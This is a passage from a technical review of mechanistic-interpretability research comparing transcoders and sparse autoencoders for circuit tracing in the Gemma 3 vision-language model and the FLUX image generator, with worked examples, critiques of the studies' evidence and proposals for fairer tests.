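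The transcoders may also delay the appearance of shared features, since sparsity can split features by modality in transcoders as it does in SAEs. A shared feature doesn't show when image information reaches the text either, because it could fire on a picture at the image positions and on a word at a text position without any information passing between them.

The graph for a picture of Mars with the prompt "This is the planet" runs from the image tokens through a general planet feature to one for Mars, which contributes most to the answer. Planet features also activate features for rockets and space shuttles, although the picture contains neither. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a visual association of ideas. Alternatively, the labels may be too specific. A feature that detects a bright curved shape against a black sky could have many spacecraft photographs among its strongest examples.

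The sea otter picture activated a feature for sea lions, and the researchers cite this as evidence of a purely visual space inside the language model. But sea otters and sea lions are both marine mammals, so the feature could reflect meaning as well as appearance. Another feature responded to pictures of sea urchins, sea slugs and sea cucumbers, which look quite different but share a habitat and the word "sea" in their names.

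#### Arithmetic in pictures

When a picture shows a sum such as 1 + 2, Gemma's middle layers contain visual features for the result, 3. Yang and colleagues also found features that respond to groups of three objects and to charts, apparently around the 3 on an axis. They conclude that the model does part of the calculation in visual space. In their supplement, they instead suggest that a group of mathematical-operation features higher in the network does the addition in semantic space. Both could be true, but they concede that they can't easily tell features that carry out a calculation from features that represent its result.

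Ameisen and colleagues had stronger evidence for their account of written sums because they tested it by intervention. For 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to compute the last digit and the approximate size of the sum along separate paths. When the researchers reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98. Only the last digit changed, as expected if the paths are separate. A similar test could show whether the features for 3 in Gemma affect its answer to a pictured sum.

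#### The sixth finger

Gemma answers "5" when given an image of a six-fingered hand and the prompt "The number of fingers in the image is". The graph has a direct path from the image tokens to "5" through a visual feature for a hand and the number five. Yang and colleagues infer that the model associates hands with five instead of counting the fingers, which fits the graph well.

It is less clear why the model doesn't answer "6". According to the main text, the model suppresses visual features for 6, but according to the supplement, the graph contains no feature for six or for six objects. The score for "6" was no higher than for unrelated digits such as 7 or 1. An attribution graph normally includes only active features, so it can't show whether something suppressed an inactive one. The feature could also be absent because the transcoders never learned it, or because the encoder failed to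 represent the extra finger. The researchers favour the encoder explanation in the supplement.

A probe on the image tokens could test whether the encoder distinguishes hands with five fingers from hands with six. Comparing graphs for a matched pair of hands could help find suppressed features. Anthropic's researchers used a matched pair of prompts in a study of hallucination, one naming Michael Jordan and the other an invented person, Michael Batkin.

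### Swapping Mars for Earth

So far these findings are interpretations of graphs. The most detailed intervention in the paper uses pictures of Mars and Earth with the same prompt, "This is the planet". To change a feature from its current strength z to a chosen value v, Yang and colleagues adjust the residual stream:

h ← h + (v − z) × dec

If a Mars feature has strength 3, setting it to zero subtracts three times its decoder vector. The researchers suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and activated those from the Earth graph. The later features and the model's answer changed to Earth-related concepts.

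The result is good evidence that these directions can carry a planet's identity in a form that later layers use. It is much weaker evidence for the graph's edges, since many graphs containing the same features would predict the same answer. Because the intervention changed both sets of features at once, it also doesn't show whether suppressing the Mars features alone would have removed "Mars".

The position of the change also matters, because a change at a text position would not test the route from image to text. Yang and colleagues judged the outcome by inspection, whereas Serra and colleagues patched the end-of-image token and measured a success rate over many pairs of pictures.

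Yang and colleagues also run all of their interventions on the replacement model. If the transcoder in the small example has learned the simpler rule ReLU(x₁), removing the question signal leaves the answer "dog" unchanged, even though the unit in the original model would switch off. An intervention on the replacement model can therefore appear to confirm the transcoder's mistake.

Ameisen and colleagues ran their interventions on the original text model, with attention held fixed. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. When they made the same change in the original model and the corrected replacement model, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. These results support using graphs to choose experiments, with less confidence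 in long chains. Neither figure measures how accurate the graphs are for images in Gemma.

Yang and colleagues also note that they studied only one model and that the amount of manual work makes quantitative evaluation difficult. Damianos and colleagues later compared transcoders with SAEs and predicted hallucinations, but again in Gemma-3-4B-it. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) raises a more general doubt in its subtitle, "Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise". A feature that copies a neuron may describe the model's computation accurately, but if the neuron responds to a mixture of concepts, the feature would too.

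### Frozen attention hides the choice of patch

Freezing attention makes the edges simple to calculate, but the graph then can't explain why attention goes to some tokens and not others. In the small example, the filler token's edge into the MLP unit is zero, even though the attention it receives halves the dog signal. The graph shows what the head copied but treats the attention weight of 0.5 as fixed.

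This matters a lot for questions about pictures, where finding the right patch is often most of the task. Suppose a picture shows a red car and a blue bicycle. For a question about the car's colour, the graph might show a "red" feature at the car patches feeding the answer "red", while for one about the bicycle's colour, it might show a "blue" feature feeding "blue". The main difference between the two runs is which patches the text attended to, and neither graph shows why it attended to them.

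Ameisen and colleagues describe the same problem in text. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced its answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options. It did not show how the model had identified 1945 as the correct year. They say this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases. *DifFRACT* (2026), which also freezes attention for each prompt, has the same limitation in an image generator.

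### Explaining attention through pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, offer a partial solution. Before the softmax, an attention score depends on the receiving position's state (the query side) and the source position's state (the key side):

score = x(query) · M x(key)

where M combines the head's query and key matrices. If SAEs express the two states as sums of features, with strengths aᵢ and bⱼ and directions uᵢ and vⱼ, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

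score = Σᵢⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢ · M vⱼ)

plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors. In the example with the car and the bicycle, suppose a text token has a feature for "asks about the car" with strength 2, and a patch has a car feature with strength 3. If M gives this pair a weight of 0.5, it adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. A bicycle feature of the same strength with a weight of 0.1 adds only 0.6. With no other tokens or features, the softmax gives the car patch 92% of the attention. The pair explains why the text reads that patch.

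Kamath and colleagues also measure how much each head contributes to an edge, to find which heads need explaining. The number of possible chains of heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. To avoid this, they train an SAE on the residual stream after every layer and draw edges only between adjacent layers. But the connections through MLPs are then no longer linear, which loses the main advantage of transcoders. They also tried alternatives that kept transcoder-like features, but reconstruction errors accumulated and error nodes came to dominate the graph, so in this case the best available explanation of attention required going back to decomposing states.

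They tested several explanations by changing features only where particular heads read them. In one prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to repeat the name "Sally" after a second mention of "Aunt". Removing the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name from the key side of the relevant heads made the model predict common aunt names instead of "Sally". In another prompt, the model had to say whether a banana is yellow. Replacing "yellow" with "red" on the query side changed where certain heads attended and switched the answer from "Yes" to "No". Checking a statement about a picture could work similarly, with the colour in the question on the query side and an image patch on the key side.

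That study did not include images, and the method's problems would be larger in a vision-language model. If a text token and each of 256 image tokens had 50 active features, there would be 50 × 50 × 256 = 640,000 feature pairs to check per head for that one text token. The split between text and image features might do less harm here than in a search for shared features, because a text feature for cars can interact with a separate image feature for cars.

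The method also explains attention scores but not the final attention weights. If the bicycle patch's score rose from 0.6 to 3, the car patch's share of the attention would fall from 92% to 50%, even though its own score stayed the same. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at competing positions, but they have no automatic way to find which ones matter.

The reply therefore shows that the limitation of frozen attention can be overcome, but it does not fix the graphs for Gemma. Open tools have been slow to adopt its approach. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), an open-source library for circuit tracing, still freezes attention and lists attention attribution as future work.

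### Would cross-layer transcoders remove the duplicates?

Yang and colleagues often saw many nearly identical visual features in the same graph. They suggest cross-layer transcoders as a remedy, which Ameisen and colleagues had already used for text. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

ŷ(l) = Σₘ W(m→l) z(m) + b(l), for all m ≤ l

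where z(m) holds the strengths of the features that read layer m. If several layers strengthen the same signal, one feature can represent all of their contributions. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's country. With per-layer transcoders, the graph contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced them to features in layer 1.

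They compared the two types on the 18-layer text model, using 10 million features for each type. The replacement score below is the share of influence on the output that they could trace back to the input tokens rather than to error nodes.

| Transcoder | Average path length | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer | 3.7 | 0.37 |
| Cross-layer | 2.3 | 0.61 |

The graphs were shorter and less of the influence came from unexplained errors, both of which would help with images.

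One obstacle to using cross-layer transcoders is their size. For a model with 34 layers, they need 595 decoder matrices, compared with 34 for per-layer transcoders. At Yang and colleagues' width of 163,840 features per layer, the decoders would have about 250 billion parameters instead of 14 billion, while Gemma itself has about 4 billion. Draye and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder in 17 hours on eight H100s, but they used a smaller dictionary and a text model with 1 billion parameters. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, and these were trained on text, so researchers cannot download one for Yang and colleagues' experiment.

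A cross-layer transcoder can also remove real steps along with the duplicates. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a research post with a later version at ICML, demonstrates this in a small network with known weights that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The network's first layer computes the two XORs, and its second layer combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly.

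The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. In the usual version, the penalty depends on the length of all of a feature's decoders joined together. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to one layer, its joint length is 1. Writing another vector of length 1 to a second layer raises this only to √2, or about 1.41. Activating a new feature in the second layer would usually increase the penalty more.

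The post also reports signs of the problem in real language models. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the top prediction came from features in the first two layers. This evidence is indirect, since nobody knows the true circuits in those models.

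In a vision-language model, the shortcut could not skip the transfer from image to text, because a cross-layer transcoder still writes only to the token position it reads from. It could skip steps before or after the transfer, such as the progression from a general planet feature to one for Mars. Comparing per-layer and cross-layer graphs of the same image would help show whether such a progression is a real sequence of steps or the repeated strengthening of one signal. If the graphs disagreed, interventions on the original model would need to settle the question.

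Some duplicates would probably remain even with cross-layer transcoders. These merge features repeated across layers, but a model can also have several narrow features for one concept in the same layer, or the same feature active on dozens of patches. Ameisen and colleagues took twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that fires on all of them. They found only more specific features that covered some of the prompts, and these became narrower as the transcoder grew.

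The benefit of cross-layer transcoders may also be smaller for images. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained them on two CLIP image encoders and explained roughly 85–95% of the variance in the MLP outputs. At patch positions, each layer's output came mainly from features in the same layer. Only the token that summarises the whole image drew widely on earlier layers. If image tokens in Gemma's decoder behave like those patches, there would be little repetition between layers for a cross-layer transcoder to merge.

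## Transcoders against sparse autoencoders on the same model

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* uses transcoders on the grounds that SAEs do not cleanly expose causal relations between features. In May 2026, Damianos and colleagues compared the two methods on Gemma-3-4B-IT. They argue that SAEs describe static states and miss the functional updates through which an image affects the text. They also report that transcoders are better at finding the image patches responsible for a word.

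### Both methods decompose the same update

Damianos and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder for every layer. Each has 40,960 features, a quarter as many as Yang and colleagues used, and keeps the 64 strongest for each token. Training used 500 million tokens in two stages. The first 200 million came from written instructions with answers, and the other 300 million came from captioned photographs and questions about photographs or computer-generated scenes. The table gives the average FVU across layers. The paper reports an SAE result only for 64 active features.

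| Active features per token | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.054 | – |
| 128 | 0.049 | – |
| 64 | 0.049 | 0.048 |
| 32 | 0.051 | – |
| Varies (penalty on total strength) | 0.078 | – |

The SAE and the transcoder are practically tied at 64 active features. This is a good result for the transcoder, which has the harder task because the SAE receives the output it has to rebuild. But the transcoder with 256 active features did worse than the one with 64, when it should have done at least as well. Training probably limited these results more than sparsity did, so a longer run could change the ranking. The averages also don't separate image tokens from text tokens.

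Damianos and colleagues applied both methods to MLP outputs, so their SAE already decomposes an update. The experiment includes no SAE trained on the residual stream, so it can't show that decomposing updates finds something that decomposing states misses. It tests only whether predicting an update from the MLP's input gives better features than reconstructing the update from itself.

### An attribution score that barely depends on the features

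To find the patches that matter for a word, Damianos and colleagues give each patch a score:

S = Σ fᵢ (dᵢ · g)

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i at the patch's position and dᵢ is its decoder direction. The gradient g measures how much the word's logit would change if the MLP's output there changed slightly. The sum covers all features in all layers.

Suppose the MLP writes (3,4) and the gradient is (2,1). One dictionary represents the write with two features, one of strength 3 along (1,0) and one of strength 4 along (0,1), for a score of 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. Another dictionary uses one feature of strength 5 along (0.6,0.8), for the same score of 5 × (1.2 + 0.8) = 10.

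The scores agree because adding up every feature's strength times its direction gives back the reconstruction ŷ, apart from the decoder's bias b. For one layer, the score is therefore

S = (ŷ − b) · g

whichever features the dictionary learned. With an FVU of about 0.05 each, the SAE and the transcoder both approximate the MLP's actual output times the gradient. Anyone can compute that product exactly without training a dictionary, but the paper does not include it as a baseline.

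The two methods can still rank patches differently because their errors and biases differ. If a dictionary had a bias of (1,0) and its features supplied the remaining (2,4), it would reconstruct the write perfectly, but its score would be 8 instead of 10. This difference would not show that either method had found better features. A transcoder is functional because its encoder describes what triggers each feature, and the sum discards nearly all of that information.

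The score also counts only what the MLPs write at the image positions, so it leaves out the adapter's vector and anything that attention added. If image tokens in Gemma change as little between layers as those in the LatentLens study, the text may get much of its information about a patch from the adapter's vector, which neither method scores.

### Removing the highest-scoring patches

The test used photographs from Flickr30K and focused on nouns and adjectives in the captions. For each word, Damianos and colleagues set the 1, 5 or 10 highest-scoring patches to zero. They measured the change in the word's probability and in the entropy of the model's prediction, which is higher when the model is less certain.

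In the examples shown, the transcoder's patches lie more clearly on the object the word names than the SAE's do. Removing the transcoder's patches also lowers the probability and raises the entropy more than removing the SAE's. The difference is clearest with 5 or 10 patches.

These examples are the only evidence for the advantage. The abstract claims "stronger and more stable effects", but stability can only be judged over many cases, and the paper gives no average across captions, no measure of spread and no count of how often the transcoder did better. It also doesn't explain how the researchers chose the examples. The claim that the patches match the right regions is also based on inspection, although boxes around the named objects would have allowed a numerical score.

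The test also has no random-patch control. If an object covers 40 of a picture's 256 image tokens, ten random patches would include only one or two from the object, so zeroing them should do little unless the zeros themselves disturb the model. Suppose the word's probability fell by 0.30 when the transcoder's patches were zeroed and by 0.25 when the SAE's were. If zeroing random patches lowered it by 0.02, both methods would have found relevant parts of the picture, but if the random drop were 0.20, most of both effects would come from zeroing patches regardless of their content.

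Damianos and colleagues also traced circuits for some captions and found paths from small image regions to the nouns and adjectives. They did not build equivalent graphs from SAE features, so these paths are not evidence that either method is better.

### Questions that do not need the picture

A second test, False Visual Grounding, pairs photographs with questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" and "What is the capital of France?" Damianos and colleagues again removed the patches the transcoder ranked highest and found that the probability and entropy hardly changed. They conclude that the transcoder responds selectively to meaningful visual signals.

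The result provides little evidence about the transcoder because the model can answer these questions without the photograph. Removing any patch should therefore have little effect, and even a method that ranked patches at random would pass the test. The paper also gives no SAE result for this test.

The sizes of the scores would be more informative than the removals, because every ranking has a top ten even when all its scores are close to zero. A working method should give the photograph a large total score when the question is about the photograph and a small one when the question is about arithmetic. Even this test might not favour transcoders, because the gradient at the image positions should be small when the answer does not depend on the image, and that would shrink the SAE's scores just as much.

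The circuit graphs for these questions show few connections between the image and the answer, which is some evidence that the transcoders don't add false visual paths, but this evidence also comes from examples. A harder test would use a photograph that could mislead the model, such as a bus with a large 40 on the front next to the question about 20 + 30. The patches showing the 40 might then affect the answer, and an attribution method could be right or wrong about whether they did.

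### Predicting hallucinations from the shape of a graph

Damianos and colleagues then asked whether the transcoder graphs differ when the model describes something false. They took 150 items from HaloQuest, a benchmark of questions that tend to provoke visual hallucinations. GPT-5 labelled 50 of Gemma's answers as correct and 100 as hallucinated. The researchers summarised each answer's graph with five measures:

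| Measure | Correct | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of nodes on a path | 3.138 | 3.129 |
| Average number of layers a path spans | 32.30 | 32.34 |
| Average distance between tokens on a path | 69.6 | 64.5 |
| Entropy of the feature activations | 3.748 | 3.705 |
| Share of the strongest feature | 0.0502 | 0.0531 |

The last three differences were small but statistically significant. A logistic regression on all five measures reached an AUC of 0.68 in five-fold cross-validation. The AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen hallucinated answer higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.50 on average, but the paper's random baseline reached 0.55 because the sample was small. With 50 answers in one group and 100 in the other, the classifier's AUC has a standard error of about 0.04, so the measures probably do predict hallucination, but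 only weakly.

It is less clear what the signal consists of. The paper's analysis finds that token distance contributes most to the classifier's output, though the exact figures are doubtful because some of the mean absolute contributions it lists are negative, which is impossible. Token distance probably depends on the length of the prompt and on how far into the answer the traced word comes. If correct and hallucinated answers differ in length, the classifier may be detecting that difference. A second classifier using only the lengths would test this, and one using the model's confidence in the words it generates would show whether the graphs add anything to signals that take less computation.

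Damianos and colleagues call the results preliminary and do not claim to compete with detectors that use the model's output. They also did not build a classifier from SAE features, so the 0.68 is not evidence that transcoders detect hallucinations better than SAEs.

### Features that fire on many words

In an appendix, Damianos and colleagues counted how many different text tokens activate each transcoder feature across 10,000 Flickr30K samples. Only 4 of the 40,960 features fired for exactly one token. About 36% fired for 2 to 20 tokens, 51% for 21 to 100, and 12% for more than 100, including 45 features that fired for all 2,413 tokens in the sample. The researchers conclude that the features are not monosemantic, meaning they do not each stand for one thing.

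The count equates tokens with concepts, so a good feature for dogs, which should respond to "dog", "dogs" and "puppy", would fail this test. Text models have many such features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* describes one in GPT-2 whose strongest inputs include "kowski", "owsky" and "zyk", endings of mostly Polish surnames. In the small model that Korznikov and colleagues trained on children's stories, one unit responds to "plan", "brainstorm" and "discuss".

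The table doesn't show that the features are good either, because it puts a feature that fires on 60 kinds of animal in the same bracket as one that fires on 60 unrelated words. The 45 features that fire for everything are hard to interpret as concepts, but judging the rest would require describing each feature and testing whether the description predicts when it fires. The analysis also doesn't show which method's features are more specific, because it lacks the same count for the SAE.

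### What comparisons in other models found

Researchers have compared transcoders with SAEs more thoroughly in text-only models, with mixed results. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* made the first careful comparison in 2024, on three models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The researchers replaced an MLP's output with each method's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. At the same sparsity, transcoders matched or outperformed SAEs trained on MLP outputs, but the researchers had tuned the learning rate only for the transcoders.

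They also inspected 50 features of each kind without knowing which method had produced them, and found 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the SAE's interpretable. Chance could easily produce a difference this small. The SAE in this test was trained on MLP inputs, which are normalised states of the residual stream, so the test comes closer than the Gemma experiment to comparing a state-based decomposition with a functional one.

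Two months later, *Gemma Scope* (2024) reported the opposite ranking for Gemma 2 2B. At the same sparsity, transcoders harmed the model's predictions more than SAEs on MLP outputs did. The report lists several possible reasons, including improvements in SAE training, an error in either study's code, and the possibility that transcoders may work less well with gated MLPs, in which one set of values scales another. Gemma 3 also has gated MLPs, so this last problem could affect the multimodal comparison too.

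Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a third method, the skip transcoder. It has an extra linear path from input to output:

ŷ = W₂ · TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W(skip) x + b₂

The linear path handles the linear part of the MLP's behavior, and the features represent the rest. In the interpretability test, a language model described each feature from examples, then used the description to predict which new passages would activate it. The table gives the accuracy of those predictions and the percentage increase in the original model's loss when the reconstruction replaced the MLP's output. A dash means the paper gives no plain transcoder result for that model.

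| Model and active features | Measure | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M, 32 | Accuracy | 70.2 | 78.7 | 80.9 |
| | Loss increase | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 160M, 64 | Accuracy | 67.2 | 77.5 | 81.1 |
| | Loss increase | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 32 | Accuracy | 71.7 | – | 79.4 |
| | Loss increase | 1.50 | – | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 32 | Accuracy | 75.8 | – | 79.6 |
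| | Loss increase | 1.60 | – | 0.53 |

Transcoder features were easier to describe than SAE features, with or without the skip path. But the plain transcoder disturbed the model more than the SAE did, while the skip transcoder disturbed it less. Damianos and colleagues use the plain design with 64 active features, the setting where its disadvantage was largest.

Paulo and colleagues advise researchers to replace SAEs on MLP outputs with skip transcoders. They extend the advice to residual-stream SAEs for a different reason, arguing that SAEs on neighbouring layers learn similar features and so waste computation. They did not train residual-stream SAEs for their comparison.

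Transcoders show their clearest advantage in Korznikov and colleagues' model with known units, where the reconstruction error was 0.010 for the transcoder and 0.038 for the SAE. One objection is that the model's MLP has almost the same form as a transcoder. They reply that it suits the SAE equally well, because every output is a sum of eight vectors from a fixed set. Even with four active features instead of the model's eight, the transcoder's average similarity to the true vectors was 0.661, against 0.378 for the SAE. This weakens the objection, but the transcoder still shares the MLP's wide, sparse layer, so ordinary MLPs may not show the same gap. In Gemma, the two reconstruction errors were nearly equal.

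Two methods with nearly equal reconstruction errors may not preserve the model's behaviour equally well. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* shows this for the text side of Gemma 3 4B. The researchers kept only the most active neurons of each MLP and passed the result through one trained linear map. This reconstructed the MLP's output much worse than a transcoder did, but it kept the model's predictions closer to the original.

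Across 13 transcoders, features that copy a single neuron typically made up about half of all feature activations in late layers. Most other features changed between training runs. In one transcoder with about 32,000 features, roughly 9,800 had a close match in a second run, and 7,600 of those copied a neuron. A comparison between one SAE and one transcoder may therefore partly reflect random variation between training runs. Transcoders did have an advantage over neurons for narrow concepts. In a test for features that detect particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for neurons.

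*DifFRACT* makes the other multimodal comparison, in an image generator that processes image and text in separate streams. It tested SAEs and transcoders on the MLP outputs of both streams at three depths. At equal sparsity, the transcoders' reconstruction error was similar or modestly lower in all six cases. This supports using transcoders for circuit tracing without losing reconstruction accuracy. Because the comparison covers only reconstruction and sparsity, it does not support the claim that transcoder features identify visual evidence better.

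### A fair test

A fair test of the claim about states and updates needs three methods on the same layers:

| Method | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Residual SAE | State after the layer | The same state |
| Output SAE | MLP's update | The same update |
| Transcoder | MLP's input | MLP's update |

Comparing the residual SAE with the output SAE shows how much it helps to decompose an update instead of a state, and comparing the output SAE with the transcoder shows how much it helps to predict the update from the input that produced it. If the output SAE did as well as the transcoder and both beat the residual SAE, the benefit would come from using the update instead of the state, and predicting it from the input would add nothing.

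All three should have the same number of features, the same number active per token and the same training data, with a separately tuned learning rate and several random starts for each. Researchers should measure reconstruction separately for image and text tokens, along with how much each reconstruction changes the model's output, since similar reconstruction error can have different effects on the output. In the Gemma 3 collection that McDougall and colleagues released, residual SAEs leave about as much variance unexplained as output SAEs, but they raise the model's loss more. This is probably because a residual SAE replaces everything in the stream, while an output SAE replaces only one layer's contribution.

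The attribution score also needs to change, because summing over all features hides the differences between dictionaries. Researchers could instead remove each method's five highest-scoring features from the original model and compare the measured and predicted changes in the logit. For the residual SAE, they should do this one layer at a time. A signal written at layer 5 stays in the residual stream, so a sum over layers would count it again at every later layer.

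A separate experiment should test whether a transcoder can describe the MLP's behaviour across many inputs, which SAEs can't do. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames that triggers another feature after the MLP. With SAEs on either side of the MLP, researchers can measure that connection for one sentence, but it may not hold for the next, where English surnames might trigger the same feature. For a vision-language model, researchers could estimate the connections from one set of pictures and questions, then predict how the original MLP responds to new combinations.

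For the patch test, a few hundred photographs would allow averages with confidence intervals, calculated by photograph because words in the same caption are not independent. At least four other choices of patches should serve as comparisons:

- The same number of patches chosen at random.
- A random group with the same shape as the method's choice, because ten adjacent patches can hide a whole object while ten scattered ones rarely do.
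- The patches that rank highest by the MLP's exact output times the gradient, with no dictionary.
- Patches from inside a box around the named object.

Replacing the patches with ones from another photograph, rather than with zeros, would avoid giving the model unusual input. False Visual Grounding would become a comparison if the researchers ran every method on two questions about each photograph, only one of which requires seeing it.

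Much of the material for this comparison already exists. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* includes transcoders and SAEs for the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs at every layer of the model that Damianos and colleagues studied. At four layers, all of these types come in the same widths, about 16,000, 64,000 and 256,000 features, and at three levels of sparsity. McDougall and colleagues also include repeat runs with different random seeds for one combination of width and sparsity. But they trained everything on text, so the three methods would first need the same further training on image tokens. Otherwise, the test might only measure which method works best on unfamiliar input.

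## Text and image streams in a diffusion transformer

In *DifFRACT*, posted in June 2026, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov apply circuit tracing with transcoders to FLUX.1[schnell], an open model that generates images from text. Tracing is harder here than in a vision-language model, which takes an image and produces text, because text and image can influence each other in both directions and the network runs several times for each image.

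### Two streams and four passes

FLUX is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step until a picture remains. FLUX.1[schnell] takes four steps. At each step, the whole transformer processes the current noisy picture as 1,024 image tokens and the prompt as 512 text tokens, most of which are usually padding.

The first 19 of its 57 blocks use the double-stream design that *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) introduced. In these blocks, image and text tokens have separate attention projection matrices and MLPs, but joint attention applies a single softmax over all 1,536 tokens. There is no causal mask, so image and text tokens can attend to each other. The other 38 blocks use the same weights for both kinds of token.

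The denoising step t affects every block. The MLP's update is

h ← h + gate(t) ⊙ MLP(x)

where x is the MLP's normalised and rescaled input and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The gate can make the same MLP output count for a lot at one step and very little at another. The text stream starts again from the same prompt embeddings at each step, so only the partly denoised picture carries results forward.

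### One transcoder for all four steps

Mazur and colleagues trained 32 transcoders, one per stream for each of the first 16 blocks. Each has 49,152 features and covers all four steps, with an adjustment to its input that depends on the step:

x′ = x ⊙ (1 + scale(t)) + shift(t)

The encoder then reads x′ instead of x.

Removing this adjustment made almost no difference to the image transcoders the researchers tested. Without it, the text transcoder in block 6 had about twice the error, and the one in block 12 needed 109 active features instead of 23 to reach the same error. However, the adjustment changes what a feature detects. If the scale for the first coordinate is 0 at one step and 0.5 at a later step, a feature that reads only that coordinate responds to the same input with strength 2 at the first step and 3 at the second. Some of a feature's apparent change of role may therefore come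 from the transcoder.

The transcoders left 4–30% of the variance unexplained in the image stream and 0.1–1.1% in the text stream. The researchers suggest this is because text MLPs transform their input less. Padding may also contribute. Most of the text training data came from padding positions, so a low average error could hide a worse fit on actual words.

When all 32 transcoders replaced their MLPs, the final compressed images had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 with the originals. In the examples shown, the composition stayed the same but textures and small objects changed. Transcoders nearly tied with SAEs on reconstruction and sparsity, but the study does not compare its graphs with circuits built from SAE features or with attention maps.

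### Edges between the streams

Each graph explains one feature at one position and one denoising step. As in the Gemma graphs, the attention weights and normalisation factors stay fixed. The gates are fixed too, and they scale what each source feature writes:

A(s→t) = aₛ × (gate ⊙ decₛ) · g

The gradient g measures how sensitive the target's input is to changes in the residual stream at the source's position, just after the source's block. Joint attention mixes the text and image streams, so a gradient that starts at an image feature also reaches the text positions.

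Suppose a text feature for "red" has strength 2, direction (1, 0) and gate (0.5, 1). An image patch puts 20% of its attention on this word and copies the first coordinate, which an image feature reads with weight 3. If we ignore normalisation and attention's own gate, g is (0.2 × 3, 0) = (0.6, 0) and the edge is 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. If the first gate value falls to 0.1 at a later step and nothing else changes, the edge falls to 0.12.

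The graph explains the target's value before the ReLU, so it can also show why a feature stayed inactive. Yang and colleagues would have needed this kind of explanation to test whether Gemma suppressed a feature for six fingers.

A graph for an image feature typically starts with about 10,000 nodes. The researchers merge copies of the same feature at different positions, then prune what remains to about 310 nodes. Merging can hide effects that cancel, such as +3 at one patch and −3 at another.

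In the pruned graphs for image features, earlier features account for 46% of the input-dependent part of the target's value, error nodes for 30% and the input embeddings for 12%. In the graphs for text features, earlier features account for 84%. The researchers removed single features from the original model and compared the effects with the graphs' predictions. The average rank correlation was 0.68 for image targets and 0.55 for text targets, which suggests that the graphs are a rough guide to which features matter.

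### Changing features and looking at the picture

Mazur and colleagues inspected roughly 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs, and tested some of the resulting hypotheses by changing features during generation. In ten experiments, annotators compared the original and changed pictures without knowing what had been changed.

To change a feature, the researchers multiply its strength by a number α. Setting α to 0 would remove the feature, but for what they call suppression, they use values from −10 to −80. At α = −30, a feature that would have written (0,0,1) writes (0,0,−30). A change this large can erase an object even if the feature contributed little to drawing it, so the results are better evidence of the effects a direction can have than of its normal role.

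The usable range of scaling factors can be narrow. Amplifying features for "right" and reversing those for "left" by a factor of 10 put a red object in the right half of the picture in 85% of cases. A factor of 30 degraded 59 of 80 pictures beyond recognition. As a control in another experiment, the researchers reversed two features with weak connections to the target (α = −30), and all 85 pictures stayed the same.

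#### Turning a dog into a cat

One graph contained a text feature that is active on the word "dog" and has a negative edge to an image feature for cats. The researchers suspected that it keeps cats out of pictures of dogs. They tested this with 36 pictures per condition:

| Prompt | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | Cat features × −60 | Cat disappears in 88.9% |
| Dog | Suppressor × −60 | Cat appears in 0% |
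| Dog | Dog features × −60 | Cat appears in 2.8% |
| Dog | Dog features × −20, suppressor × −30 | Cat appears in 36.1% |

The last row suggests that the suppressor matters once the dog signal is weaker. But the dog features also received a smaller push than in the row above, which might have left more of an animal to turn into a cat. Testing the dog features at −20 alone would separate these effects. The researchers acknowledge that they did not isolate the suppressor.

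#### White stop signs

When the prompt asks for a white stop sign, FLUX often draws a red one. In the graph for an image feature that detects red, text features associated with stop signs raise its activation and features for "white" lower it. The researchers reversed this red feature together with three others, chosen either from the graph or by one of three simpler rules. The table gives percentages for 8 prompts with 30 pictures each, all at α = −80.

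| How they chose the other three features | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change to the model | 36.2 | 62.9 | 0.8 |
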